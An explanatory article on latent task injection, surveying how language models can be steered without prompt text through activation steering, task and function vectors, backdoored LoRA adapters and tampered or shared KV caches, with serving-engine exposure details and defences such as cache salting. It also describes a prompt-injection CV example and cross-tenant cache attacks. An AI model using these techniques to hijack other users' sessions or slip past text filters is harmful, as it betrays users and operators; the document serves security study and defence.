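# Latent task injection: attacks on language models through activations, adapters and cached states

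## What does it mean to implant a task without text?

Latent task injection is an attack on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and AI agents, in which the attacker changes the model's internal states or a component added to it. The model then pursues a task or takes on a disposition that no text in the victim's prompt asks for. In better-known attacks, someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the model follows it. Many defences are *prompt-level safeguards*, which act on the text entering the model. For example, an input filter scans incoming text for suspicious instructions, and a ranking rule has the model put its operator's instructions above anything in a document. These safeguards have nothing to act on when the attack never appears as text in the victim's prompt. How much an attacker gains from this depends on which parts of the system they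 can reach and what changing those parts can make the model do.

Research has concentrated on three targets. *Activations* are the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computes at each layer for each piece of text. An *adapter* is a small file of added weights that changes how a base model behaves. The *KV cache* stores vectors for text the model has already processed, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The attacks use the same arithmetic that engineers use to alter all three for ordinary reasons.

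### From text to answer

A transformer, the standard design for language models, first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token position as carrying a running vector, called the *residual stream*, that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers bring in information from other positions, while the MLP layers between them work on each position separately. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it to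 the text and repeats the process.

The residual stream is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues note that information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. So if an outsider adds a vector at a middle layer, the later layers receive it summed with the model's own results, with no mark of where it came from.

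Text enters a model only at the lookup, and the layers after it compute on vectors regardless of what produced them. *Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on supplying models with compressed records of past experience, feeds vectors into a model in place of part of the text. To check that this introduced no errors, the researchers fed in the vectors of ordinary, known tokens and compared the result with supplying the tokens themselves. When the model always chose its most probable next token, both methods gave identical output, and the underlying probabilities barely differed.

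### Changing activations and weights

The simplest way to intervene on activations is addition. At some layer, whoever runs the model takes the residual-stream vector $h$ and replaces it with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a *steering vector* and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention, following the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026). Suppose the stream had only two coordinates, and the second tracked how formal the reply should be. With $h = (2, 1)$, $v = (0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 3$, the stream becomes $h + \alpha v = (2, 4)$, and the layers above compute the rest of the answer from that. A negative $\alpha$ moves the stream in the opposite direction.

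Adding the vector changes neither the prompt nor the weights. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), the same vector's effect on the output depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows.

Steering relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model represents concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in the space of its activations. A direction can combine many coordinates, since real models don't set aside one for each trait. Researchers dispute how generally the hypothesis holds, but Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering needs only enough approximate linear structure for a push along some direction to have a predictable effect. Researchers have also extracted directions for whole tasks, called task vectors.

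An experimenter can also overwrite a model's internal state. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a harmless example. The researchers ran a model on each question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied a single internal state from the reasoning run into the answer-only run. Some transplanted states led the model to the correct answer and others did not. The model, the answer-only prompt and the rule for picking tokens stayed fixed, so any change in the answer had to come from the transplanted state, and studies of latent attacks depend on the same inference.

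Adapters change the weights. The usual type is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* in 2021. The weights of a layer form a matrix $W$. Retraining all of it is expensive, so LoRA leaves $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

In practice, a scaling factor multiplies $BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original, so the files are small enough to share easily. A user can also add the scaled $BA$ to $W$, after which the model runs at its normal speed and contains no separate adapter.

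For an input $x$, the adapted layer computes $Wx + BAx$. The adapter's contribution, $BAx$, depends on the input, whereas a steering vector of fixed strength always adds the same $\alpha v$, and its effect varies only through later layers. An adapter can in principle contribute almost nothing on most inputs and a great deal on a few. This pattern matches a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present.

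Ostermann and colleagues compare adapting a model to changing how something moves over a landscape. Prompting changes the starting point, fine-tuning reshapes the ground by changing weights, and steering deflects the path along the way. They count reversibility among the advantages of steering, because its effect ends when the additions to the model's activations stop. Reversibility can also hinder a defender, because someone who inspects the model's files afterwards will find the stored weights unchanged.

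### Changing what the model has cached

Attention layers move information between token positions. At each position a layer computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, number $T$ in the sequence, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and uses the results to weight their values:

$$\text{Attention}(q_T, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_T K_{1:T}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V_{1:T}$$

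The rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector. The softmax function turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is a weighted average of the value vectors, where each position's key determines how much its value counts.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while the model generates new tokens. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *HIJACKKV*, an efficient system therefore stores these vectors in the KV cache and computes new ones only for the newest token. The model then works from the stored vectors without processing the earlier text again. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) describe the cache in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* as effectively the model's memory of everything that came before.

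A toy example shows what follows if someone tampers with that memory. Let the cache hold two positions, and let the current query match both keys equally well, so that each position gets a weight of one half. Their values are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The attention output is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0, 1) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

Now replace the second value with $(1, 0)$ and leave everything else alone:

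$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 0) = (1,\ 0)$$

The same two tokens still appear on the user's screen, in the operator's log and in the input to any filter that scans the prompt. But the layer passes on a different vector, and everything above it computes from that vector. If the system discarded the cache and reprocessed the text, the second value would be $(0, 1)$ again and the output would return to $(0.5, 0.5)$.

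Tampering with a key would instead change the weights. If a new second key shifted the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, the original values would give an output of $(0.9, 0.1)$.

The example shows that cached states can change a result while the text stays fixed. It doesn't show how large or useful the change would be in a real model, which has many attention heads in many layers and may hold thousands of positions in its cache. If a thousand positions had equal weight, replacing the value at one would move the output by only a thousandth of the difference between the old and new values. Real attention is usually far less even, so some positions matter much more than others.

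A cache can also fail to match its text when no one has overwritten a stored number. After a few layers, a sentence's residual streams contain information from the preceding text, and the model computes the sentence's keys and values from those streams. The same sentence therefore gets different cached states after different openings. *Prefix reuse* avoids this mismatch by reusing stored states only when all the preceding tokens match. *Position-independent reuse* uses a passage's stored states wherever the passage appears, whatever came before it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the states of an innocuous passage may encode an earlier context that someone else wrote and that never appears in the later user's prompt.

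### Prompt injection and latent task injection

In a *prompt injection* attack, the attacker gets text into a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the American standards agency NIST (2025) attributes many security weaknesses in language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user typing the prompt, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in a source the model will later read, such as a web page.

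*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV. The candidate has added a line to the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and report that this candidate is the best fit. If the attack works, the model completes what *SecInfer* (2025) calls the injected task instead of the target task.

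Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone can fully patch prompt injection. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) lists current mitigations, including detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize real instructions, and marking which parts of the input are data. The agency argues that all of these try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that has none built in. It prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that outsiders can trick into using its authority for their benefit.

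*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the related term "jailbreaking" for getting a model to violate its safety policies, and "prompt injection" for getting it to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions.

*Latent task injection* means causing a model to pursue a task or disposition by changing its internal states or added components, with no text in the victim's prompt asking for it. In a latent version of the CV attack, the CV has no planted line and the employer's prompt is ordinary, but the model runs with a tampered adapter, or the system has loaded altered cached states for a standard passage of the prompt. The summary is still glowing, and someone who checked every word of the CV and the prompt would find no reason for it.

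"With no text" refers only to the victim's prompt. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues studied, the attacker submits text in a separate request, and only the resulting cached states reach the victim. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived directions in the model's internal states from runs in which an ordinary text attack had succeeded, then applied those directions to runs without the hostile text. With a backdoored adapter, the victim's prompt may even contain the trigger, perhaps an ordinary word that does not request the hidden behaviour.

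Latent task injection is a descriptive label for several lines of work, with no settled definition. The researchers mostly use other names, such as "KV cache hijacking" (Zhang and colleagues), "History Swapping" (Ganesh and colleagues) and "latent attack" (Wang and colleagues). The similar phrase "latent injection" often has nothing to do with security. *ActiveMem* (2026), for example, uses it for a memory technique that adds learned vectors to an agent's KV cache to help with long tasks.

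General taxonomies cover latent task injection unevenly. Natanzi and Tang's table of vulnerabilities by lifecycle stage lists malicious adapters under packaging and supply chain, but has no entry for altered activations or caches. NIST lists control over training data, queries, outside resources and model parameters among an attacker's capabilities. Writing to a running model's activations or cache doesn't clearly fit any of these, even though how realistic many of these attacks are depends on who can do this and in which kind of deployment.

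### Three outcomes

"The attack worked" can mean quite different things in this literature, and the differences matter more than the success rates.

The weakest result is *degraded output*, in which the model makes mistakes, rambles or repeats itself. Wang and colleagues tested a team of model instances that pass cached states to one another instead of written messages. They counted an attack as effective when the team failed on questions it had answered correctly without interference. On a set of school mathematics problems, the strongest intervention they report cut accuracy from 87% to about 3%. They also compared their directions with random ones and checked that the output remained valid, to rule out that any crude disturbance would have done the same. But the attacker only wanted wrong answers of any kind, and the study did not cover jailbreaks, data theft or the misuse of tools.

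A *shifted disposition* is a change in how often a model behaves a certain way across many requests, such as refusing harmful ones more or less often. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as openness or self-awareness and then gave them harmful requests, some with simple jailbreak wording added. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response, by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. None of the traits was explicitly about refusal, so a disposition can shift as a side effect, with no attacker involved. A steering vector that weakens refusal makes the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, but whoever writes the prompt still chooses the task.

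The outcome that takes the strongest evidence to establish is a *specific task chosen by the attacker*, which the model carries out although the victim asked for something else. This is the closest counterpart to prompt injection. The attacker has to fix the goal beforehand, and the model has to meet it on clean prompts much more often than it would by chance. Zhang and colleagues claim a result of this type, with an average success rate of 94% on a single attempt at making other users' sessions produce attacker-controlled output. Their figure and the 57 points in the steering study both concern "attack success", but they measure different events, so comparing them doesn't show which method is stronger.

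Some results fall between these categories. When Ganesh and colleagues replaced part of a model's cached history during an explanation of espresso brewing, 64 of their 324 configurations clearly shifted the topic towards the life cycle of stars. In some of these, the model later drifted back to coffee. Some other runs stayed on topic but simply degraded into repetitive or incoherent text. The researchers had chosen the topic of stars in advance, so the shift was not just damage. But it is much less specific than making a model recommend a particular candidate or send a particular file, because a topic doesn't determine what the model says about it.

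These outcomes match the attacker goals that NIST distinguishes only roughly. Weakened refusal serves what NIST calls misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. An attacker-chosen task is an integrity violation, in which the system produces output that suits the attacker's objective. Degraded output could be an attack on either availability or integrity. Endless repetition is an attack on availability because it deprives users of a working service. Wrong answers in valid form, like those that Wang and colleagues aimed for, are closer to an integrity violation, and users are much less likely to notice them.

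## What evidence shows that models hold tasks as internal representations?

An attacker can implant a specific task through a model's internal states only if the model holds tasks there in a form that can be copied from one run to another. The evidence that models do this comes from research on *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a capable model answers "slow". The prompt never mentions opposites, so the model has to infer the task from the pairs. In October 2023, two groups independently showed that they could copy the inferred task from a model's internal states on one prompt into its internal states on another.

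### Moving a task between prompts

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles such a prompt in two stages. Its earlier layers compress the examples into a single vector, the *task vector*, and its later layers apply that vector to the new word. In symbols,

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\ \theta(S))$$

where $T$ is the model, $S$ the examples, $x$ the new word and $\theta(S)$ the task vector. The examples affect the answer only through $\theta(S)$.

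To test this, they ran a model on examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, followed by a dummy query, and copied a middle layer's residual-stream vector at the final arrow. They then gave the model a prompt with only a new word and an arrow, and replaced the vector at that arrow with the copy. Since the dummy query differed from the new word, the copy couldn't just contain the answer. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the models with the copied vector reached around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the copied vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

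In another experiment, the prompt did contain examples, but of a different task from the injected one. Given examples of picking the last item in a list, the model picked the last item 95% of the time without the injection. When the researchers injected the vector for picking the first item, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. The injected task usually overrode the examples, though the prompt contained no explicit instruction.

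Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the task in attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each move information separately. They gave GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, prompts whose example inputs and outputs were mismatched, so that the examples revealed no task. Then they replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on correctly matched prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They kept the ten most influential of the model's 448 heads and summed their average outputs to get the *function vector* for the task. A function vector is added to the model's state, whereas a task vector overwrites the state at one position. *Attention Mean Fields* offers another way to choose the heads.

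*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks GPT-J's attention heads by how much their output on a task differs from their usual output.

On six simple tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation, GPT-J answered 5.5% of queries correctly when given no examples. Adding a function vector at the last token raised this to 57.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the models got right when given ten examples, so these numbers measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

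The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When one prompt introduced the missing word as a synonym of the given word, GPT-J supplied an antonym 53% of the time with the vector and 2% without it. GPT-J dates from 2021 and wasn't trained to follow instructions, so this result doesn't show that a vector can overrule an explicit instruction in a current chatbot. Todd and colleagues nevertheless warned that bad actors might abuse models by "injecting or amplifying functions that cause undesirable behavior".

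A function vector triggers a task that later layers carry out. Its effect drops sharply when researchers add it near the top of the model, where little computation remains. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) traced part of this process in Gemma 1 2B, a small Google model. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break an activation into a few active features. Some features detect that the prompt has just completed an example of a task, and these feed others that make the model perform it. About 90% of the task-performing features' activity fell on arrow tokens. When the researchers disabled the detecting features, the performing features shut down too.

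### A task vector as one combined example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjectured that an injected task vector works like a single example, blended from all the examples in the original prompt. Their theory concerns simplified transformers with linear attention, trained on problems where each answer is $y = Wx$ for some hidden matrix $W$. At the arrow positions, these models form a weighted sum of the example inputs, $\bar{x}$, and a weighted sum of the example outputs, $\bar{y}$. With only this blended pair to learn from, the model's estimate of the hidden matrix is

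$$\hat{W} \propto \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top}$$

A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that every output is a multiple of $\bar{y}$, whatever the input.

This implies that a single vector should fail on two-way tasks, such as turning lower-case letters into capitals and capitals into lower case, unless the task is copying ($y = x$) or sign reversal ($y = -x$). The matrix would have to satisfy both $\hat{W}x = y$ and $\hat{W}y = x$. Both $x$ and $y$ would then be multiples of $\bar{y}$, so we can write $y = cx$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

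LLaMA 7B largely behaved this way. With ten examples in the prompt, it switched letters to the opposite case every time. Task vectors scored 91% for lower case to capitals and 99% for capitals to lower case, but only 55% when the task combined both directions. The model still produced the right letter but chose its case at close to chance. When the task was to switch nouns between singular and plural, accuracy was 76% with examples and 51% with a task vector. Copying and antonyms were exceptions. Task vectors scored 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, compared with 83% on antonyms with examples. The antonym result fits the theory if the model represents opposites roughly as vectors of opposite sign.

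Dong and colleagues also estimated which attention links mattered most to the answer. Each example's output token drew mainly on its own pair, and the final arrow then drew on all the outputs, just before the layer where injection worked best. Their results for LLaMA 13B also fit the idea that a task vector is a blend of examples. On linguistic tasks, accuracy was 56% with one ordinary example in the prompt and 85% with a task vector made from ten.

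The proofs cover only the simplified models, so the evidence for real ones comes from these experiments. The translation result is weaker evidence than the others, because LLaMA 7B managed two-way translation between English and French only 54% of the time even with examples, and its 35% with the vector partly reflects a weak model. Letter case is the clearest test, because the model had plainly learned the task and the vector still failed to convey it.

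### Which tokens carry the task

A task representation that works in another prompt is available only briefly. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a Google DeepMind study, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used question-and-answer prompts. They copied vectors from several formatting tokens, such as the letter Q and the line break, into prompts without examples. In Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, vectors from the colon just before the answer reliably transferred the task, while vectors from most other tokens transferred almost nothing.

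Yet a simple classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens. So a defender who can read a task from a model's activations at some position hasn't necessarily found a representation that would make the model perform it.

Even the vector from the colon failed on some tasks. When the model had to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, the vector recovered less than half the accuracy that 32 examples gave. The researchers suggest that counting may require the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single vector doesn't restore.

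Other prompts chained tasks together. In one case, the model had to give the antonym of one word and then name the company behind a product, so the correct answer to "opponent, iDisk" was "ally, Apple". Copying the vector at the colon transferred only the first subtask. A representation of the next subtask formed later, at the comma before its answer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, copying the vectors at these commas gave 46% accuracy on the output that immediately followed and 0.2% on later outputs. The vectors' effect lasted longer on some tasks that repeated one operation or rearranged a whole list, so the length of the answer wasn't the only obstacle.

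### Differences between models

In Gemma 3, task vectors transferred but function vectors did not. The same procedure for function vectors worked in Qwen3, Alibaba's model family. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspect, but haven't confirmed, that the way Gemma 3 normalises activations and the growing size of its residual stream make the added vector too weak in later layers. Since overwriting the state worked and adding to it didn't, the failure is stronger evidence about the method than about whether Gemma 3 represents tasks.

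Such failures are common. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested task vectors, function vectors and another steering method on up to 36 models from 14 families. Results varied widely, and many models showed no improvement or got worse, even after a search for good settings.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports more success with six models, including two versions of Gemma 2. Its function vectors are average differences between residual-stream states with and without examples, which is simpler than summing the outputs of chosen attention heads. With these vectors, the models gave the correct past tense 82–98% of the time, but correctly reversed the letters of a word only 3–39% of the time. Accuracy at naming the category a word belongs to ranged from 9% in one model to 90% in another. These figures are the best results across many layers and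 strengths.

The vectors tended to work where a model already did fairly well without examples. Nadaf concludes that they redirect the model's existing abilities rather than teaching it new ones. The vectors sometimes worked even when standard readings of the intermediate layers didn't reveal the correct answer.

Results from small transformers trained from scratch are similarly mixed. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that task vectors formed on simple mathematical problems, but they were often weak, depended on the input format and became less distinct in deeper models. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods developed for word tasks failed on numerical functions. A learned weighting of the attention heads did better, but researchers still have no agreed way to compute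 a task vector.

### Beyond single words

A vector can also be less specific than the examples it was extracted from. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* extracted vectors from examples of translation from English into a single language.

This 2026 paper reports that, in three models with 2–3 billion parameters, the same vectors also promoted correct translations into other languages. A promoted word may only have moved up the model's ranking without being chosen. Still, the vectors evidently captured something closer to "translate" than to "translate into French".

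Task and function vectors can work for one negation task and mostly fail on a closely related one. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested them in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". The vectors reached about 80–90% accuracy when the task was to find the negating word, but only 0–50% when it was to mark the part of the sentence that the negation affects. Accuracy was measured only on sentences that the models handled correctly with ten examples, so the models could do the second task, but the vectors mostly failed to trigger it. Longer answers may be part of the difficulty, although the vectors also had little effect on GPT-J when it had to give only the last word of the affected part.

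The most recent comparison, *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), extends to multi-step arithmetic. It compares single vectors with the *task operator*, a richer intervention that rescales and shifts the output of every attention head across many layers and positions, including while the model writes its answer. The table gives the paper's accuracy figures for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

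| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2% | 53% | 64% | 72% | 71% |
| Upper case | 0% | 88% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal | 0% | 6% | 6% | 52% | 48% |
| GSM8K | 38% | 41% | 42% | 76% | 80% |

The failures on reversal and arithmetic therefore come partly from the limits of single vectors, since a change spread across the model can carry much more of what the examples provide. However, the GSM8K prompts already contained the problem and an instruction to think step by step. The operator improved the model's performance on a task the text had set, which is different from implanting a plan the text never mentioned.

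The experiments support the claim that someone who can write to a model's activations can often make it perform a simple task that its prompt doesn't request, provided the model already has the ability. Making an agent find a particular file, send it to a particular address and then resume its normal work would be far more demanding, because the implanted task would have to persist across unrelated subtasks and preserve exact details. None of these studies tested anything comparable. A change in disposition, such as a weaker tendency to refuse, doesn't require a multi-step plan. Adapters and cached states can hold far more information than one vector, so the limits of task vectors don't automatically apply to them.

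## Who can reach activations, adapters and caches?

In the experiments that moved task vectors between prompts, the researchers ran the models themselves, so they could overwrite any vector. Most attackers can't do this. A customer using a hosted chatbot cannot set its activations, and a stranger who publishes an adapter may never have access to the computers that load it.

The table sorts attackers by what they can read and change. One person can hold several of these positions, but each row lists only what that position allows.

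| Attacker | Can read | Can change | Likely victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person running an open-weight model | Weights, activations, adapters and caches on their own machine | All of these | Users of any service they build on the model |
| Supplier of a component | The component and any public base model | The component, before anyone installs it | People who install it, and their users |
| Insider or intruder in a serving system | Whatever their part of the system handles | The same, such as cached states in storage or in transit | The system's users |
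| Attacker who induces hardware faults | Usually nothing directly | Some bits in memory, with limited control over which | Anyone whose data is in the same memory |
| Ordinary tenant | Their own answers and how long these take | Their own prompts, and through them the contents of a shared cache | Other tenants |

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, and the person running it controls the whole computation. Free tools make it easy to read and change the model's activations. For example, *vLLM-Lens*, a research plug-in on the British government's GitHub account, reads the residual stream and adds steering vectors to it in models of up to a trillion parameters. Researchers use it for work such as lie detection, but anyone can install it. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, reading the activations at one layer slowed the model by about 20%.

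An attacker who posts a backdoored adapter on a sharing platform doesn't need access to the victim's computer, because the victim downloads and installs the file. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among four kinds of access an attacker might have: adding harmful examples to someone's training data, editing the weights directly, publishing a backdoored adapter, and uploading data through a provider's fine-tuning interface. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) treats adapter downloads as a software supply-chain problem, though the company sells the products it recommends as defenses. Steering vectors carry a similar risk if they have undisclosed effects.

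Access varies most among insiders and intruders. Wang and colleagues, whose attack made a team of model instances fail, write that someone could get the access they assumed through several routes, such as compromised servers, debugging tools that expose intermediate states, and outside software that stores caches or passes them between models. Ganesh and colleagues describe how an attacker might alter a cache, either by changing stored states before the model reuses them or by intercepting them as they move between a protected processor and the less trusted chip that does the heavy computation.

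An attacker can also use hardware faults to change memory without software permission to write to it. In the best-known technique, Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to someone else. The program has to run on hardware that uses the same memory, so sending prompts is not enough. Random flips in a weight or cached vector are more likely to damage the output than to implant a task, so an attacker who wants particular behaviour has to flip particular bits. Error-correcting memory repairs many such faults, and operators can also run different customers' programs on separate hardware.

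### What serving software exposes

Operators usually run a model through a *serving engine*, a program that loads the model, schedules requests and manages the KV cache. Three common open-source engines are vLLM, SGLang and llama-server, which many people use on personal computers. Their documentation shows which functions are on by default and which an operator must enable. The table draws on vLLM's *Security* guide, its pages on *Prompt Embedding Inputs* and *Extract Hidden States*, SGLang's list of launch options, and Debian's August 2026 manual page for *llama-server*. *Prefix caching*, a handbook page from Modular, which has its own engine, confirms the caching defaults for vLLM and SGLang.

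| Function | Default |
|---|---|
| Prefix reuse | On in vLLM, SGLang and llama-server |
| Adapters | Off in all three until the operator enables or names them |
| Steering vectors | Off in llama-server until the operator names a file; available in vLLM through plug-ins |
| Embedding inputs (vectors in place of text) | Off in vLLM |
| Giving users the model's activations | Off in SGLang; vLLM saves them to files if the operator configures this at launch |
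| Saving the KV cache to disk or other storage | Off in SGLang and llama-server |

Prefix reuse is therefore the only one of these functions that is on by default. Operators have to enable the others, and the documentation sometimes includes cautions for reasons unrelated to latent attacks.

With embedding inputs enabled, a vLLM request can carry vectors in place of some or all of its text, even in the system message, which normally holds the operator's instructions. vLLM's developers tell operators to enable this only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the engine. They don't mention that a text filter can't read the vectors. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, a guide to the company's Dynamo serving software, presents the missing text as a privacy benefit, since users can convert sensitive text to vectors before sending it. The option is off by default in both vLLM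 and Dynamo. The sender still controls only their own input, so the main risk is to a provider that wants to screen its users, or to a user whose app builds the request for them.

Adapters raise a different problem, because one person may load an adapter that many people use. A vLLM operator can choose adapters at launch, or change two settings to let clients load new ones at runtime. vLLM's developers call runtime loading insecure and say only trusted administrators should have access to it. NVIDIA's Dynamo can also add adapters without a restart. According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, it can fetch them from local files, cloud storage or Hugging Face, a site where people share models. An operator who loads adapters from a cloud folder is trusting everyone who can write to it.

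Steering is harder to reach in vLLM. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM Hook v0*, complain that the engine gives developers too little control over a model's internal states. Their plug-in opens those states both to steering and to defensive uses, such as detecting hostile prompts from the model's attention patterns. An operator who blocks this access to keep attackers out may also block monitoring that could catch an attack.

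With *vLLM-Lens*, users can attach a steering vector to a request. The engine normally processes several people's requests together, so the plug-in tracks which tokens belong to each request and applies the vector only to the tokens of the request it came with. As a result, one researcher's experiment doesn't affect another's results, and a tenant using the plug-in as intended would steer only their own answers.

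Plug-ins carry a further risk because they contain code. A malicious adapter can change only what the model computes, but a malicious plug-in could also alter the prompts, the answers or the server itself. When vLLM starts, it automatically loads most kinds of installed plug-in unless the operator restricts them. It loads plug-ins that add new web addresses to the server only if the operator names them.

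Whether a server's defaults are safe also depends on who can reach its controls. SGLang and llama-server start without a password or access key, but they accept connections only from the same machine. That is reasonable on a laptop, but not if an operator opens the server to a network without changing anything else. In vLLM, an access key protects some of the server's functions and leaves others open, including one that replaces the model's weights. vLLM's developers recommend putting another server in front that passes on only the requests ordinary users need.

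When an operator runs a model across several machines, the machines may send cached states to one another. vLLM doesn't encrypt this traffic, so its developers tell operators to isolate the network. An intruder on a badly isolated network would have much the same access as the attacker Ganesh and colleagues assumed.

### What customers of a hosted model can reach

A *hosted model* runs on a provider's computers, and customers use it through an interface. The provider decides which functions the interface offers. In the most restricted case, customers can only send and receive text, so they can't choose an adapter or access activations.

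Some providers also sell fine-tuning. In the arrangement that Li, Liu and colleagues describe, the customer uploads training data and sees the resulting model's answers but never gets its weights. The customer therefore influences the weights only indirectly, through data the provider can inspect. Inspection may not be enough, because their survey also found that entirely harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety training.

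The cache is where one customer's requests come closest to another's. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* page names OpenAI and Anthropic among the providers that use prefix caching in their public services. It also explains how vLLM decides which states a request may reuse. The engine divides each prompt into blocks of tokens and gives block number $i$ an identifier:

$$b_i = \text{hash}(b_{i-1},\ t_i,\ e_i)$$

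Here $t_i$ is the tokens in the block, $b_{i-1}$ is the previous block's identifier, and $e_i$ is anything else that could change the states, such as which adapter is in use or which image the prompt contains. The hash function turns these inputs into a short identifier for the block. Since each identifier depends on the one before it, changing the first word of a prompt changes the identifier of every block.

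Suppose a block holds four tokens and two prompts share their first ten. The second prompt can reuse the first two blocks, but the engine computes the third again because only two of its four tokens match. The reused states are the same ones the engine would have computed for the second prompt, and vLLM's developers say that prefix caching doesn't change the model's output. An ordinary tenant can therefore add states to a shared cache but can't use exact prefix reuse to give other users the wrong ones. Position-independent reuse doesn't require the earlier text to match, which let Zhang and colleagues influence other users' sessions with ordinary queries.

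This protection depends on two different texts never getting the same identifier. Versions of vLLM before 0.11 didn't guarantee that. The current default, the cryptographic hash SHA-256, makes such a collision extremely unlikely, but operators can choose a faster hash with weaker guarantees.

The identifier also doesn't show whether the stored vectors are intact, because the engine computes it from the tokens and the other inputs. An insider could therefore alter the vectors without changing the identifier, and the engine would then use the altered states for the next matching prompt.

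Tenants can also use a shared cache to learn what other users' prompts say. The first word of output arrives sooner when the beginning of a prompt is already cached, so a tenant can guess how another user's prompt starts and time the response to check the guess. vLLM's guide cites research in which this timing difference distinguished cached from uncached text with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using shared openings of only eight tokens. The attack reveals text but doesn't change the victim's answer.

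The countermeasure is a *salt*, a secret value that the engine mixes into the first block's identifier so that only requests with the same salt can share cached states. A provider can give each customer a long random salt, but vLLM doesn't apply one by default. vLLM's caching page describes the protection as having no performance overhead, but its security guide warns that salting makes the cache less efficient. The guide is surely right when two customers use the same long document, because with separate salts the engine has to process it twice.

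A tenant can use cached images to alter another customer's answers, as well as to observe timing. A vLLM client can give an image its own label so that the engine doesn't have to hash a large file repeatedly. If two customers use the same label for different images, the model answers both from whichever image arrived first, even though the victim's text is unchanged. The guide tells clients to use long random labels. Omitting the label also avoids the problem, because vLLM then hashes the image itself.

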